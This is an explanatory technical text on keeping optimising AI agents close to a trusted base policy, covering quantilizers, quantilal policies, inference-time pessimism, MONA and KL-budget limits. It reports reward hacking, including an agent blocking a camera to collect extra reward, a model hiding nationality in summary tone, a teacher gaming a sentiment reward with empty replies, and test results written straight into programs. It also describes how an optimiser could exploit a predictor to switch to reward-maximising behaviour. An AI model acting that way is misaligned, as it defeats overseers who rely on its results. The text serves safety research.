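### One budget for the whole run

A quantilizer can keep a many-step search close to the base policy by choosing among complete policies, as in the example of the ten-day trading plans. Picking from the top 1% makes no run more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base policy. This limit covers the whole run, so the longer the run, the less each step can depart from the base policy on average.

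In the coin-flip example, splitting a total factor of 100 evenly across T flips lets each flip become at most 100^(1/T) times as likely to come up 1.

| Flips | Factor per flip | Ones, budget split evenly | Ones, choosing from the top 1% of complete sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.58 | 79% | 91% |
| 100 | 1.047 | 52.4% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1.0046 | 50.2% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 1.0005 | 50.02% | 51.3% |

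Best-of-2 at each bit, with no overall budget, gives 75% ones at every length.

The even split does badly because only the sequence of all ones would use the full factor of 100, and that sequence almost never appears in a long run of flips. Choosing among complete sequences applies the same factor to sequences that do appear. A stepwise search could match this by weighting each flip by the chance that the finished sequence will be in the top 1%, but that requires exact scores for unfinished sequences. Even then, the advantage over the base policy fades as the run gets longer.

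### Limiting the states an agent visits

A less strict approach limits how often the agent is in each state, rather than how likely each complete run is. It applies to finite decision processes, which have a fixed set of states and known probabilities for where each action leads. If each state carries some unknown, non-negative harm, and the agent's share of time in every state is at most ten times the trusted policy's, then its expected harm is also at most ten times the trusted policy's.

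A quantilal policy is the one that maximises

average reward − η × (largest ratio of time shares over all states),

where η sets the price of departing from the trusted policy. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proved that a computer can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, provided that later steps count for less at a constant rate.

This can allow much more than a limit on complete runs. In the earlier example, human traders sell on 10% of days, and ten days of selling in a row cause a crash. If the state is the number of consecutive days of selling so far, human traders are on the first day of a streak 9% of the time. An agent that sells every second day is in that state 50% of the time, or 5.6 times as often. It never reaches the second day of a streak, so it never causes a crash, even though it sells five times as much as the humans. A limit on complete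 runs would forbid this, because a human trader would produce that exact pattern over 100 days about once in 10⁵² attempts.

The guarantee covers only harms that the chosen states capture. If a crash depended on total sales over a month, a state that recorded only the length of the current streak would miss it. Putting the whole history into the state would cover every kind of harm, but it would bring back the strict limit on complete runs. It would also give a language model so many states that an algorithm running in time polynomial in their number would still be too slow.

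### Distrusting unusual outputs

Two other proposals deal with the evaluator's errors on rare outputs. The more cautious selection rule that Huang and colleagues proposed alongside their analysis of best-of-n is called InferenceTimePessimism. It works as follows:

1. The software draws N answers and scores them.
2. It finds a threshold λ such that the weights max(0, (score − λ)/β) average to one over those answers.
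3. It goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one it accepts.

Answers that score below the threshold are never selected. Above it, the weight rises linearly with the score, so if scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer becomes more than roughly 1/β times as likely as under the base policy. Drawing more samples doesn't raise this limit, because β is set separately from the number of samples.

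The rule approximates the best trade-off between score and a penalty called the chi-squared divergence, which is (C − 1)/2, where C is the coverage number of the new policy. This penalty increases much more than KL divergence when the new policy shifts towards outputs that are rare under the base policy. If the base policy writes a passing program 1% of the time and the new policy always does, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 49.5.

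With the right β, the shortfall in quality stays within a constant factor of √(C × ε²), the minimum for any method. Choosing that β requires knowing C and the evaluator's error ε. A poor choice weakens the guarantee, but it doesn't get worse as N grows.

In the experiments, both methods could draw up to 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini. The table shows how much accuracy changed relative to a single sample when using the smallest and the largest of the four reward models.

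| Test | Smallest: best-of-n | Smallest: pessimism | Largest: best-of-n | Largest: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MMLU (maths and chemistry) | −5.6% | −0.7% | +16.2% | +21.1% |
| MATH | +3.3% | +3.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Across the 12 combinations of test and reward model, pessimism did better in eight and trailed by less than one point in the other four. Many of these differences are not statistically significant, and the comparison used the best β for each case. The clearest benefit of pessimism is protection against a bad reward model.

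Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this rule too conservative because it holds back every unusual answer equally, including the good ones. Their method lowers each answer's score separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base model. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike the network's training data, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score.

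With Llama 3.2 3B and the same small reward model, ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks that the small network had not been trained on, best-of-512 scored 1.7% without the penalty and 11.0% with it. Picking the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model scored 22.1%, so the reward model did more harm than good on those tasks. The proof that the penalty helps covers only a simplified linear setting.

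Neither method keeps its benefit when extended to many steps. Both score complete responses, so a developer can treat a whole run as one long answer, but then they don't guide the choices along the way. Applying InferenceTimePessimism at each step would let the factors of 1/β multiply again. The coverage number, C, multiplies too. For two independent programs that each pass 1% of the time, C is 10,000, and the guaranteed shortfall is ten times as large as for one. A familiarity penalty on single steps would have a different weakness, because a series of ordinary steps would never trigger it.

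### Approval without later consequences

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) changes what an agent learns from instead of measuring its distance from the base policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows it, so an agent can learn a setup step whose reward comes much later. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) rewards each action only for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, so the actual later results never affect the earlier action's reward.

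The agent therefore has no training incentive to set up a trick that earns reward in a later step, even one the overseer could not have recognised. It can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step helps.

In one experiment, an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original project's published data. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never blocked the camera and did the task as intended in 99.9% of games.

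Oversight was easy in the original experiment because approval came from a policy that already solved the task properly. Heath replaced this overseer with a learned one. The best run still showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million originally, and an agent that fails in most games has little opportunity to cheat. The pilot therefore can't establish whether MONA stays safe with a realistic overseer.

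A stepwise search could follow the same principle by choosing each step on an overseer's judgement alone. That would rule out the most common way of scoring unfinished work, which is to complete it several times and look at the results. Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar kind of approval on loan decisions. The agent had to summarise an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide using only the summary, although nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. When approval came from letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary.

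An agent trained with MONA can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The MONA paper gives the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve of it. MONA can still improve on imitation, because recognising a good step is easier than finding one. The paper doesn't recommend MONA for today's systems, for which it considers monitoring enough.

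It also does nothing to prevent single-step cheating, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. And an agent can still stumble on the first step of a longer trick if that step earns approval for some other reason.

### When the base policy is only a prediction

All the limits on distance assume that the base policy is safe. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this assumption fails when the base policy predicts what trusted people would do.

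A careful predictor shouldn't rule out an action without evidence against it. Suppose people would never press a certain button, but a predictor of their behavior gives pressing it a probability of 1 in 1,000 in an unfamiliar situation. An agent that presses it with that same probability has zero KL divergence from the predictor but infinite KL divergence from the people.

Their theorem shows how an optimiser can exploit this over a long run. An ideal predictor would weigh every possible explanation of people's behaviour and give simpler ones more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit needed to describe the explanation. One explanation is that people act normally, and another is that they act normally until some event happens for the first time, then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before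 then can separate them.

If the second explanation takes 20 extra bits to describe, the predictor assigns it about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent can then switch permanently to maximising reward after the event, with a total KL divergence of at most about 14 nats. This bound depends on how simple the event and the goal are to describe, and doesn't rise with the number of steps after the switch.

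Real language models are not ideal predictors, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy continued a conversation as a student. A second, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The software enforced a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats for diverging from the base model, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then went silent too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, giving the teacher a reliable half point per turn. The first few empty replies used much of the budget, but they made further silence more likely under the base model, so later ones used less. With 10 nats, the teacher moved partly toward the same behavior. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations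 to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

They also made conversations longer without increasing the total budget. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. If the budget per token were what mattered, the teacher should have behaved more normally in the longer conversations.

A silent teacher is a mild failure, and the experiment didn't test whether catastrophic plans are also simple to describe. It does show that an average limit over a long run can allow a permanent change of behaviour at the beginning. A strict limit on each complete run works better. If no run can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the predictor, the switch with a weight of one in a million could occur in at most about one run in 10,000. But developers can't measure how often the predictor itself would cause harm in situations that nobody has seen, and long agent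 runs tend to produce such situations.

Cohen and colleagues propose a base policy that can ask a person for help. It keeps every explanation of people's behaviour that is still plausible and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. The remaining probability goes to asking for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this policy is at least as close to how the real people behave. A person has to be available, although requests become rarer over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation for a large language model, so there are no experiments.

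### What a tight limit gives up

In the ten-function program example, a complete draft is right once in 10 billion attempts, while a stepwise search succeeds 95% of the time. If no class of complete programs may become more than 100 times as likely as under the base policy, the success rate can't exceed one in 100 million. Allowing a 95% success rate would mean raising the limit to a factor of 9.5 billion. A harm that the base policy causes once in a billion attempts could then happen in every run without exceeding the limit.

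Stepwise search also adds little when the limit is a factor of 100. With the same scores, a developer could produce any distribution within that limit by drawing complete outputs and accepting each with a suitable probability, which takes about 100 draws on average. Stepwise search might produce the same distribution with fewer draws, which could matter for an agent whose runs take days, but it can't add to the distributions available within the limit.

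To keep more of the gain, a developer has to limit only the departures from the base policy that could do harm. The quantilal policy does this by ignoring the exact order of sales and counting only streaks. This approach requires knowing in advance what harm depends on, which the original quantilizer guarantee did not require.
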